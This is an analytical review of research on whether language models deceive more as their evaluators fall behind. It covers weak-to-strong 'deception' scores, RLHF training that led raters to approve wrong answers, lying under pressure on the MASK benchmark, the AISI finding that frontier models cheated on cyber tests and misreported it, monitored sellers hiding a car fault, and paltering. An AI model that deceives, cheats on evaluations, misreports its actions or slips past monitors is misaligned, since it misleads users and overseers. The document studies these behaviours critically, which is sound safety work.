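A comparison of taxis with Uber suggests that such changes matter. Liu, Brynjolfsson and Dowlatabadi matched trips that had the same best route and found that taxis took detours of about 7% on airport routes, with longer detours for non-local passengers. Taxi drivers were more likely than Uber drivers to exploit such opportunities, and MIT Sloan reports that drivers who switched to Uber changed their behaviour accordingly, though they would have known the city just as well as before. Uber differs from taxis in its fares and its complaint channels, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. But Uber drivers were more likely to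 detour on airport routes when surge pricing, the extra charge at busy times, was high.

Sellers also differ in how honest they are. Tang (2020), in *Individual Heterogeneity and Cultural Attitudes in Credence Goods Provision*, found that some New York taxi drivers almost always take detours, while others almost never do. In the laboratory, 27% of sellers gave customers the right repair in every round, even with no safeguards. A rise in average fraud may therefore come from a dishonest minority finding more opportunities. Customers in such a market have some chance of meeting an honest seller. Millions of people using the same AI model don't have this protection, because a disposition to deceive in certain situations would affect all of them.

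### When a costly signal becomes cheap

Generative AI made one human signal, the tailored job proposal, much easier to produce. On Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short-term work, applicants send employers a price and a written proposal. Before tools such as ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal to the job took time, and Galdin and Silbert (2025) estimate in *Making Talk Cheap* that abler workers found this easier. A tailored proposal therefore signaled ability, as a degree does in Spence's model.

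Galdin and Silbert studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job, and measured effort by how long applicants took to apply after opening the job post. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised the chance of getting the job as much as a $26 lower price did. Better proposals also reflected more effort, and effort predicted successful work.

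After these tools spread, employers placed much less value on tailored proposals, and a good proposal no longer predicted that the worker would complete the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, higher-scoring ones tended to take less effort. The average number of applications per job more than doubled, from 29 to 63.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the introduction of that tool, which only some workers could use. Access made cover letters more closely tailored to the job, while the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate and was larger among experienced employers. Employers turned to applicants' work histories instead, but these may be a poor substitute. Galdin and Silbert estimate that the characteristics employers can observe, including a worker's reputation on the website, explain only about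 3% of the variation in ability.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market from data collected before ChatGPT and used it to simulate hiring without informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had little but price to go on. Average wages fell by 5%, while employers were slightly better off because the savings on wages outweighed the loss in ability. Stafford's *When trusted signals collapse* presents the hiring changes as having happened on the website, but they are results of the simulation. Actual hiring could have changed differently, because AI also affects what workers can do and which jobs employers offer.

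In this case, convincing signals became easier to produce, which led to pooling, where strong and weak applicants send similar proposals. Applicants' knowledge of their own ability and their desire for the job did not change, and employers' skill at judging the finished work need not have changed either.

Text from an AI model never took this kind of effort, so an evaluator who treats polish as a sign of care is relying on a habit learned from human writing. Employers on Freelancer.com could drop the habit because they saw how jobs turned out. According to Stafford, Galdin and Silbert also suggest that employers could use short trial contracts to see workers' ability directly. A trial helps only an employer who can recognise good work.

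## Do models become less honest as their evaluators fall behind?

To test whether a language model becomes less honest as its evaluator falls behind, researchers need to know the correct answers when the evaluator doesn't. They usually handicap the evaluator by choosing a smaller model, setting a time limit or withholding information, and then compare its verdicts with answers they already have.

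A wider gap could change how often a model deceives, how often the evaluator catches it, and how much harm each deception does. These are easy to confuse because people can count only the deceptions they catch. Suppose a model deceives on 10 of every 100 tasks and the evaluator catches 8 of those 10. If the evaluator later catches only 4, the model's record looks better even though it is as honest as before, and the number of deceptions that go uncaught and do harm triples from 2 to 6. If each deception also does twice the damage because the model now handles larger jobs, the total harm is six times as great.

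No study has yet shown cleanly that models deceive more often as their evaluators fall behind. The evidence that training for approval makes false answers harder to catch is somewhat better, but still disputed.

### Strong students and weak teachers

Collin Burns and colleagues devised a way to simulate human supervision of models that know more than people do. A weak language model learns a task from human labels. It then labels new examples, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The stronger model often outperforms the weak one on the task.

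In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) asked whether the student's remaining mistakes fall where the teacher couldn't notice them. The models had to pick the less harmful of two responses to a prompt. A model counted as knowing the answer if, after training on human labels, it gave the right response a probability of at least 75%. The test questions therefore fall into four groups, depending on whether the teacher, the student, both or neither know the answer. If a second goal conflicts with harmlessness, the student will have to give up some right answers, and they set out the order in which a safe student would do so.

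| | Teacher knows the answer | Teacher does not know |
|---|---|---|
| **Student knows** | Third, because the teacher could notice the mistake | Last, because the student could get it right and the teacher could not notice a mistake |
| **Student does not know** | Second, because the student is unsure and the teacher could notice | First, because both are unsure |

They trained each student once on the teacher's labels alone and once with a conflicting goal added. In the explicit conflict, the training rewarded the student for favouring a harmful response whenever it already leaned that way. In the implicit conflict, the student also trained on 4,000 examples of helpful responses, which creates a conflict because being helpful sometimes means being less cautious. The deception score is the share of answers made wrong by the conflict that are on questions within the student's knowledge but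 outside the teacher's. If the conflict makes 200 answers wrong and 80 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.4.

In the first experiments, with four sizes of GPT-2 and two OPT models, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some passed 0.5 when the teacher was the smallest GPT-2. The score rose with a stronger student and fell with a stronger teacher when the other model stayed the same. This pattern held when students received only the teacher's choice of response, without its confidence, and in tests with Mistral 7B and Llama 3 models.

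This rise is partly arithmetic, because a stronger student can answer more questions that the teacher can't, so more of any set of mistakes will fall on those questions. Yang and colleagues found that the score grew faster than the number of such questions, especially in the explicit conflict, and concluded that stronger models are probably more prone to deceive. But the score can also grow faster because the teacher's labels are least reliable on the questions it can't answer. A conflicting goal should overturn the student's answers most easily there, even if nothing in the student tracks which questions the teacher can answer.

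Suppose the teacher doesn't know the answers to 60% of the questions, and the spoiled answers are spread evenly over only those questions. If the student knows the answers to a third of those questions, the region covers 20% of all questions and the deception score is 33%. If a stronger student knows two thirds, the region covers 40% and the score is 67%. The score rises by 33 percentage points and the region grows by only 20, although the conflict affects both students in the same way.

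Yang and colleagues also trained students only on labels the teacher got right with high confidence, and the scores didn't improve. This suggests that wrong labels are not the whole explanation. However, these students had no labels for the questions the teacher found hard, so their answers to those questions may still have been the easiest to overturn.

An intermediate supervisor helped somewhat. When the weak model taught a medium-sized model, which then taught Mistral 7B, the deception score was consistently lower than when the weak model taught Mistral directly. The intermediate model probably knew some answers that the weak one didn't. Yang and colleagues describe the remaining problem as large.

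The experiment provides little evidence about signaling in the strict sense, because the student has no receiver to mislead. The teacher labels the data once, before the student trains on it, and never responds to the student's outputs. The experimenters infer "deception" from where the student's errors fall. They also supplied the conflicting goal, so the results show where a conflict causes errors, not whether a wider capability gap creates one. Most of the models are now several generations old.

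A later study, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the training method matters. Osooli and colleagues trained Llama models as teachers and students on two sets of human preferences about harmful responses, using either imitation of preferred responses or reinforcement learning. They then measured the share of each student's mistakes that the student made confidently while the teacher was unsure.

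| Preference data | Teacher's training | Student trained by imitation | Student trained by reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Imitation | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Reinforcement | 0.6% | 45.7% |
| HH-RLHF | Imitation | 2.3% | 16.2% |
| HH-RLHF | Reinforcement | 4.0% | 7.3% |

The share was higher under reinforcement learning in all four comparisons, but this is partly a result of how it is measured. The measure counts a mistake only if the student gave the right response a probability below 25%. In the setting with the lowest share, the student's confidence had a standard deviation of only about 0.12, so the student rarely made confident mistakes of any kind. In the setting with the highest share, the standard deviation was 0.30. Osooli and colleagues describe their results as exploratory. They did not set up a conflicting goal or vary the size of the gap, so their work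 is not a replication of the rise that Yang and colleagues reported.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) varied the capability gap between student models and their teachers. Students with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) improved more under a teacher of the same size than under one with 1.5 billion. A wider gap thus seems to make a teacher less useful, but the paper did not measure whether students deceived their teachers.

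### Raters who approved more wrong answers

Evaluators can fall behind a model because they lack time, not only because they lack knowledge. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave 35 people three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. They gave ten engineering and computer science students ten minutes to judge a program. The raters judged outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which.

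Wen and colleagues rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated the quick checks that the students had used in a pilot study. For the questions, they trained one model against a task-specific reward model and another against a reward model based on general user preferences.

The table shows the results before and after training. The last column applies the earlier condition for honesty, where g is the gain from a false answer that passes.

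| Task and reward | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved | Penalty needed to deter a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.7g → 1.9g |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.9g → 2.4g |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.4g → 0.9g |

After training, the models were hardly better at the tasks, but raters approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The raters had not become careless. The student raters who checked programs spent slightly longer on them than before training, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. The trained model's incorrect programs often passed all of these tests, and their logic was more tangled, which made them harder to read.

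The earlier models of lying assumed a fixed probability of detection. Here that probability fell during training, even though the model knew little more about the tasks than before. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded a model for correct answers, it misled raters far less often. That fits the formal account of evaluators who see only part of what happened, in which rewarding a model for looking good leads it to mislead them.

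In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems with the question-answering experiments. They found that the code kept only 482 tokens, or word fragments, of passages that average about 5,000, so the model could seldom have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the passage at all, so it could judge only whether an argument sounded right. When they reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

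They then gave both models the full text, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Reward and accuracy now rose together. When they took most of the text away again, accuracy dropped sharply, but reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the newer model or the reasoning must have helped too. They tested only the version with the general reward and did not repeat the study with human raters.

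Wen and colleagues replied that many developers shorten texts in this way, and that a reward model without the passage represents a person who has no time to read it. That is true of some evaluators. But a model that has seen only a tenth of a story doesn't have access to the correct answer either. The question-answering results therefore show what a model learns when both it and the reward model lack that access, not how a well-informed sender deceives a badly informed receiver.

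The programming result is less affected. The code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this and the other flaws they found explained most of the effect. However, the result rests on ten students, and Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, so it doesn't show how the effect changes as the gap widens. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewards for approval can encourage misleading answers, but they question how far this experiment measured that.

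### Larger models and honesty under pressure

Many tests of "honesty" ask factual questions and count the right answers, so a model can improve its score by knowing more. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) instead compare what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. For each of 1,500 factual claims, they first give the model a task in which the truth is inconvenient, such as writing a press statement. They then ask it about the fact several times in neutral terms and take a consistent answer as its belief. They count a lie if the model's statement in the task contradicts that belief, and they count a wrong belief only against accuracy.

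They tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Grok 2 lied most often, on 63% of the claims, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, on 27%. No model was openly honest on more than 46% of the claims, since models also evaded many questions. Among 27 models, those trained with more computation were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but less honest (−0.60).

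The scoring method may explain part of this apparent decline in honesty as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues count a model as not lying about a claim if it has no consistent belief about it, so a model that knows little has fewer chances to lie. Suppose a small model has beliefs about half the claims and lies about 60% of those, while a large one has beliefs about 90% and lies about 40% of those. The small model lies about 30% of all claims and the large one about 36%, so the large model scores as less honest even though it lies less often when it has a belief.

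Larger models may also be better at doing what a prompt asks. In some of the tasks, the user wants text that would mislead someone else, so the model's lie serves the user. Such a lie is dishonest towards the eventual reader, but it isn't the failure that signaling theory predicts when a model knows more than its evaluator. The benchmark doesn't vary how much the evaluator knows.

The trend may no longer hold for every developer's models. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview published in June 2026, describes one researcher's tests of seven newer models. Accuracy still rose with computation, and most of the new models fell on or below the earlier trend line for honesty. Two were much more honest than the trend would suggest and were also among the most accurate. The preview gives no figures, so we can't yet tell how large the difference is, but two such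 exceptions would be enough to show that models don't inevitably lie more as they become more knowledgeable.

### Cheating and owning up

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined a related behaviour in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026). The models took cybersecurity tests in which they had to find a hidden sequence of characters while following set rules. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the limits of the task to reach the goal. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat.

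Every model tried to cheat in some runs, but cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability. AISI infers that how developers train a model has a large effect, not just how capable it is. This is the best evidence against a simple rule that more capable models behave worse, because it covers recent models and cheating that the experimenters did not ask for.

A model can cheat without being deceptive if it then admits what it did, but these models' own accounts were unreliable. When AISI asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some said it was allowed, which AISI notes may be a real misunderstanding of the rules. Many models did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning, while in other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating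 and then went ahead.

The finding about frequency also depends on how reliably cheating is detected. AISI used another language model to search the records of each run, and treats the results as a lower bound because this monitor may miss cases. Suppose a weaker model cheats in 10% of runs and a stronger one in 18%. If the monitor catches 90% of the weaker model's attempts but only half of the stronger model's, the measured rate is 9% for both. Actual cheating could therefore rise while detected cheating stays flat, though there is no evidence that this is happening.

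AISI points out that cheating could have worse consequences even if it doesn't become more common, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to detect. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model's attempts to cheat reached beyond the test and set off a security alert. The attempts did no damage, but a less secure system might not have stopped them.

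### Bargaining with a weaker buyer

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) had models of unequal ability act as the buyer and seller of a used car. The seller was told that the car, priced at $12,600, would soon need a new transmission costing about $6,000. The buyer was told only the car's mileage, asking price and market value. A third, small model read the seller's private reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment.

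The experiment can show whether the seller's behaviour changes with the buyer, but not how often models would choose to hide the fault, because the instructions told the seller to hide it. Each pair negotiated 100 times. Coffey and colleagues checked 20 warnings for each seller by hand, and the last column of the table uses the share that were correct to estimate the number of real cases.

| Seller | Buyer | Warnings | Correct when checked | Estimated real cases |
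|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 2 billion parameters | Qwen, 2 billion | 179 | 65% | 116 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 2 billion | 108 | 90% | 97 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 27 billion | 103 | 90% | 93 |
| Qwen, 235 billion | Qwen, 235 billion | 83 | 90% | 75 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 95% | 91 |

The smallest seller set off by far the most warnings, although Coffey and colleagues expected the opposite. Some were false alarms, triggered when the seller confused its role or wrote incoherently, and removing them eliminates much of its lead. The researchers also suspect that the small monitor missed more deception by the larger sellers, whose reasoning is longer and more complicated, but they checked only the messages it flagged.

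Comparing results for the same seller is more useful. The largest Qwen model set off 83 warnings when selling to a buyer of its own size, 103 with a smaller buyer and 108 with the smallest. The theory predicts this increase, but the differences are modest and Coffey and colleagues ran no significance tests. Each seller message could set off a warning, so a weak buyer that prolongs the conversation would also raise the count, even if the seller were no less honest.

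The gap most clearly affected how buyers responded to a warning. With the 27-billion-parameter buyer and the largest seller, the share of negotiations that ended without a sale rose from about 8% to 41% when the monitor was on. The smallest buyer, facing the same seller, still bought the car more than half the time. Many of the sales were well above a fair price, which would be roughly $5,000 to $6,500 if you subtract the cost of the repair from the market value.

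Detection therefore did not protect the weakest buyers, who lacked the skill to act on the warnings. In the earlier models, a detected lie hurts the sender because the receiver responds to it. A seller who can talk a warned buyer into paying anyway loses little by being caught. Telling the largest seller about the monitor did not make it more honest either. The number of warnings rose from 103 to 109. The buyer walked away more often, in 56% of negotiations, but too late to change what the seller said.

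### Claims that nobody can check

All these experiments depend on someone who knows more than the evaluator. Yang and colleagues had human labels, Wen and colleagues had answers from people with no time limit, and Coffey and colleagues invented the faulty transmission themselves. Nobody has that advantage for claims beyond what any person knows.

A researcher has to show that a claim is false before showing that it is deceptive. If a model reports that an insecure patch is secure and no expert can find the hole, researchers will count the report as true. The model's honesty record would then improve as evaluators became less able to find holes, even if its behavior did not change.

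The researcher also has to separate deception from error, which requires estimating what the model knows. Yang and colleagues used the model's confidence after training on human labels, but a model can be confident by luck, or have low confidence in something its other outputs suggest it knows. Ren and colleagues used the model's answers to neutral questions, which works only if the model is honest when it isn't under pressure. If training had taught a model to give the same convenient falsehood with and without pressure, the benchmark would count the falsehood as a mistaken belief rather than a lie.

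Looking inside the model could in principle avoid this. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, the probe had scored 99.3% at spotting faulty code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. It did little better than chance on the models from Wen and colleagues' own experiment, whose falsehoods arose in training without being deliberately planted. One possible reason is that these models didn't represent their answers as wrong, which would have left the probe nothing to find.

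The number of missed cases is especially hard to estimate. AISI tested its monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, so the test can't show how often the monitor misses cheating that people also miss. Using two different methods helps only partly. Suppose one method finds 40 deceptions, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's 40, so its 30 cases are probably about half the total, which would be 60. But this assumes that the two methods miss cases for unrelated reasons, and the estimate would still be 60 if there were another 100 deceptions that neither method can detect.

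Handicapping the evaluator avoids some of these problems, because the researcher can check claims that the evaluator can't. The results apply to harder claims only if the model responds to its evaluator's limits the same way whether or not anyone else could discover the truth. A selectively deceptive model might deceive only when no one could, and it would then appear honest on a test made up of checkable claims.

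Evaluators sometimes learn only later whether a model's report was true. An attacker may find a hole in a patch a year after the model called it secure, and the developer can then count how many such reports were false. But the developer has probably replaced the model by then, and a report still counts as honest if nobody has found the hole.

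## Do models become vague or pooled when their interests differ from the user's?

Most experiments on the honesty of language models count false statements or mistaken approvals. Those counts can't show whether a model with a stake in the user's decision becomes vague, sends the same message for different facts, or states exact falsehoods. In theory, such a model would give a sceptical user broad ranges and a trusting user exact figures that are too high.

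### Language models in Crawford and Sobel's game

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) had language models play the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game. Each model saw a number between 0 and 1 and wrote one short message to a receiver. The prompt explained that the receiver would read the message and then try to match the number, but that the model's own payoff was highest if the receiver chose a number b higher than the true one. In the earlier testing example, the sender would be a model that knows the software needs 40 hours of testing and wants the user to buy 44.

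The original plan covered four models, five levels of bias and three wordings of the prompt, with 200 numbers for each combination. Hasani Balyani and colleagues later added more prompts and four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, bringing the total to 39,569 messages. In place of a receiver, a program called a decoder learned from pairs of messages and true numbers which number to infer from each message.

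The table shows how much information the messages carried under the three original wordings. A score of 1 means the message reveals which twentieth of the range contains the true number, and 0 means it reveals nothing. The averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B because about 16% of its replies broke the format rules.

| Bias (b) | Messages in the most informative equilibrium | Information in theory | Information from the models |
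|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | One for each number | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

A larger bias made the messages less informative, as the theory predicts, but they always carried far more information than any equilibrium allows. The models typically stated the true number plus their bias, so when the answer was 40 hours, a model would report 44. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Prompts that instructed the model to maximise its payoff produced almost the same results as prompts that stressed honesty.

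The decoder could undo most of this exaggeration by subtracting the bias. Judging from the reported losses, its typical error was less than an hour at a bias of 4 hours, compared with 11.5 hours in the four-message equilibrium. At a bias of 12 hours, its typical error was about 4 hours, compared with 19 in equilibrium.

However, the decoder had learned the correction from true answers, which made the messages nearly harmless to it. A user who knows neither the bias nor the true answers to earlier questions can't work out the correction, and will buy the 44 hours that the model's incentives favor if they take the report literally. The experiment can't show whether the models' replies were suited to the decoder or to this trusting user, because both lead to the same observed messages. An evaluator too far behind the model to find out the true answers is more like the trusting user than the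 decoder.

### Why vagueness did not pay

Vague messages would have left the models worse off in this experiment. If a model reports exactly, the decoder works out the true 40 hours, and the model loses 4² = 16 because its target was 44. If it uses the four ranges from the equilibrium, the decoder's choices are still 4 hours below the model's target on average, but they also miss the true need by varying amounts, which raises the model's average loss to 148.

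Exact reports are not an equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's game because once the user always subtracts 4, a sender gains by adding 8. The models had no opportunity to learn this, since they received no payoffs and the decoder adapted afterwards to whatever rule they had followed. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their results don't show what models would do when vagueness benefits them.

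They also tested whether the models could produce the equilibrium when given a hint. The prompt gave the number of ranges but not their boundaries, which the model could work out from the rule that each range is 4b longer than the one below. Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct range in 84% to 99% of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 did so in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 did so in 20% to 64%, and the four models without reasoning almost never did. None of the reasoning models adopted the equilibrium without the hint. Using it usually made them worse off, as the hint increased the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias.

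Stating the right ranges doesn't prove that a model worked them out, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. As a control, the researchers asked for two more ranges than can exist at that bias. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the impossible number and gave a range from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of its messages, while every other model did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 often complied, sending labels such as "Interval 9", so it may only have been reproducing a familiar pattern.

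### How a faulty decoder can create apparent pooling

The first analysis of the hinted messages was wrong because the decoder took the first number in each message and put them all on one scale. It read "Interval 7" as 7 and a range from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 had stated the exact seven-range equilibrium in 80% of its messages, but the analysis reported only two distinguishable groups and an information score of 0.17. After Hasani Balyani and colleagues changed the decoder to treat ranges, labels and single values differently, it found six groups and a score of 0.54.

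They found a similar fault in the method for counting groups. Its penalty for each extra group was so large that the method could never find more than two groups, even in perfect data. An alternative decoder that used only a numerical summary of each message's meaning couldn't recover the values of the numbers in the messages, and treated nearly exact reports as almost uninformative.

All three faults made informative messages look pooled, and the theory predicts pooling. A faulty decoder could therefore make an experiment appear to confirm the theory. To guard against this, the researchers also searched the text of every message for a correct range, which requires no fitted model.

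### Senders that learn inside the game

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, trained a sender and a receiver together instead of describing the game to them. The sender keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each combination of fact and message. After each round, it moves the entry it used part of the way towards the payoff it received:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × payoff

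Here α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1, a payoff of −0.01 changes an estimate of −0.04 to −0.037. The sender chooses messages with higher estimates more often, and experiments less as training goes on. The receiver uses the same method to learn which action to take after each message. Neither starts with a language, so a message means nothing until both have learned to use it.

In 1,000 runs at each level of bias, with six evenly spaced facts, the pairs nearly always learned to group neighbouring facts together. Their messages became less informative as the bias grew, and useless when theory allowed no informative equilibrium. At intermediate levels of bias, the pairs settled on the most informative equilibrium or the next best. For example, if the six facts are needs of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 hours and the bias is 17.5 hours, the most informative equilibrium has one message for the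 lowest two needs and another for the other four. At lower levels of bias, the learners often revealed less than theory allows, whereas the language models always revealed more.

In one variation, low facts were more common than high ones, and the receiver sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the messages, while the sender did better. Condorelli and Furlan had no convincing explanation for this.

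The outcome changes if the receiver adapts faster. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a similar learning sender, but their receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally. They prove that the sender never settles on any of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria if the bias is more than half the distance between neighbouring facts.

In the simulations, the sender uses one message for a group of the highest facts, while the messages for lower facts keep changing. A sender that knows the need is 40 hours learns to use the message for a higher need. The receiver learns to respond less to that message, so senders with higher needs move up too. Eventually, senders rarely use the lowest message except when experimenting at random. The receiver then comes to treat it as a sign of an average need, so senders near the middle start using it and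 the cycle repeats. At any moment, the messages below the top group come close to revealing the exact fact. Both sides do better than in the best equilibrium.

This depends on the receiver keeping up with the sender. Calvano and colleagues suspect that a slower receiver would get less information, because the sender would be adapting to responses the receiver had already changed. The cycles might then grow or communication might collapse, but the researchers haven't tested this.

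The theory fits training better than prompting, because in training the payoff changes the sender's rule. In the language model experiment, the payoff was only described in the instructions, so habits the models had learned earlier, such as giving a number when a task calls for one, could continue without being rewarded or penalized.

However, the senders in the simulations are tables of 36 or 441 numbers, with no earlier training and no shared language. Language models start with a language in which "44 hours" means 44 hours, which may make exact exaggeration easier to learn than a code of ranges. Calvano and colleagues gave their messages natural meanings by adding a small penalty for departing from them, or by including some receivers who took them literally. The same patterns appeared again, so a shared language may not be enough to prevent pooling.

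Conflicts created by prompts also matter, because businesses often give the models they deploy their own instructions. A shop may tell its assistant to favour certain products, which creates a conflict with customers even if training didn't. But experiments that use prompts can show only how the existing model handles a conflict, while training can change how the model behaves in later conversations that mention no conflict.

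### Confident claims and misleading truths

A model can mislead in more ways with ordinary language than with a single number. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) reused the simulated shop where they had earlier compared immediate customer ratings with ratings based on outcomes. They recorded what a small Llama model claimed about a feature the customer wanted, before and after training on immediate ratings. Depending on the case, the model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't mention the feature. The customer could see only the price.

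| What the assistant's information showed | Claimed the feature was present | Made no definite claim | Claimed it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 88% → 98% | 9% → 1% | 4% → 1% |
| Not mentioned | 21% → 85% | 62% → 10% | 17% → 6% |
| Absent | 12% → 68% | 26% → 6% | 62% → 26% |

Training made the assistant less vague. Before training, it avoided a definite claim almost three times as often when the feature was absent as when it was present, although it had the information in both cases. It may have been softening bad news, or, as a small model, it may have had difficulty reading that a feature was absent. After training, it replaced most of these vague answers with false claims that the feature was present.

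The result was partial pooling on a confident claim. If the three situations are equally common, as they were in the test, the share of claims that the feature was present that were backed by the assistant's information fell from 73% before training to 39% afterwards. That is only slightly above the third that a customer could expect without hearing anything. Claims that a feature was absent were rare but remained fairly reliable.

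This fits the earlier model in which vagueness helps only if the evaluator would probably catch an exact lie. The customer could not check the feature before rating the conversation, so a confident falsehood was a better way to earn approval than a vague answer.

Liang and colleagues also compared the assistant's claims with its beliefs, which they estimated from the probabilities it gave to answers in a multiple-choice question. Their "Bullshit Index" is

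1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly. It is also 0 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes, since r is then −1, so they check the sign of r to identify systematic lying. It is close to 1 if the model makes the same claims whatever it believes. A high index is therefore a sign of pooling, whether the messages sound vague or exact.

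The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the assistant had become less committed to reporting the facts, more than it had become confused about them, although their estimate of its beliefs may be incomplete.

They then asked an AI judge to look for four kinds of misleading language, in the shop and in new scenarios covering 100 assistant roles. The last column of the table shows the estimated effect of each kind on how much customers benefited from their purchases, with the other three held constant.

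| Kind of language | Increase after training, shop | Increase after training, assistant roles | Effect on customers' benefit, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric: fluent text with no useful content | 39.8% | 9.4% | 0.11 → 0.08 |
| Weasel words: vague qualifiers that avoid a firm statement | 26.8% | 9.9% | −0.15 → 0.04 |
| Paltering: true statements chosen to mislead | 57.8% | 7.9% | −0.49 → −0.89 |
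| Unverified claims: confident statements without evidence | 55.6% | 9.4% | −0.58 → −0.53 |

Weasel words increased least in the shop and did no detectable harm there after training, while paltering became almost twice as harmful. For example, an assistant selling an investment fund can palter by mentioning its strong past returns and leaving out its high risk. Each statement is true, so a reviewer who checks claims one at a time would find nothing wrong. To notice the problem, the customer would need to know what else the assistant should have said.

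The pattern was different on political topics, where weasel words were the most common of the four kinds in all five models tested and appeared in 36% to 83% of answers to questions about political opinions. A firm answer to such a question would displease many readers, so there is more to gain from being vague than in the shop. But people also disagree about these questions for good reasons, and a qualified answer may be the honest one. The frequency of vague wording doesn't show which explanation is right.

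All four kinds of misleading language also became more common when Liang and colleagues prompted models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests. Unverified claims increased by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where weasel words increased by 14%. A model may therefore openly bias a number it reports and still mislead in prose, where it can choose what to mention.

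These measurements are rough. People who judged the same texts hardly agreed on which were misleading, with agreement scores of 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI judge matched the majority verdict 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority verdict is a weak standard when the people judging hardly agree. The models are also several generations old. The table of claims about product features is stronger evidence because the researchers controlled what the assistant was told.

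### Strategic vagueness and honest uncertainty

A model is strategically vague when it withholds information it has because the full answer would be rewarded less. The wording alone can't reveal this, since "This patch may contain security problems" can be an honest report from a model that is unsure or an evasive one from a model that has found a security hole.

*Unknown Unknowns* (2026) uses a test that can easily miss this distinction. It gives an AI judge a prompt and a response and asks the judge to look for strategic vagueness, with signs such as "experts say" and qualifiers such as "possibly". Because the judge has no information about what the model knows, it could flag an honest expression of doubt and pass a confident claim that the model would make regardless of the facts.

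Models often fail to express doubt when they should. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged, meaning they used a word or phrase that signals uncertainty, in 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their right ones, so a hedge was only a weak sign of error. Some questions left out information needed to identify what they were about. When models answered these anyway, they stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information only 6% of the time. These confident mistakes reduce what a user can learn from the answers, but they don't necessarily serve any interest of the model.

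Hedges can also be informative. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped claims from a Qwen model and a Llama model by how certain the claims sounded. The Qwen model was right 80% of the time when it expressed confidence, 42% when it used words such as "likely", and 28% when it said it wasn't sure. The Llama model's accuracy followed the same order. This kind of vagueness helps users because they can rely less on the doubtful claims. However, the Qwen model expressed neither confidence nor doubt in 67% of its answers, and those were right 59% of the time.

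None of these studies compares the same model's answers when the evaluator can and can't check them. Comparing easy and difficult questions wouldn't be enough, because the model may also be less certain about the difficult ones, and would then hedge more on them even if it were honest.

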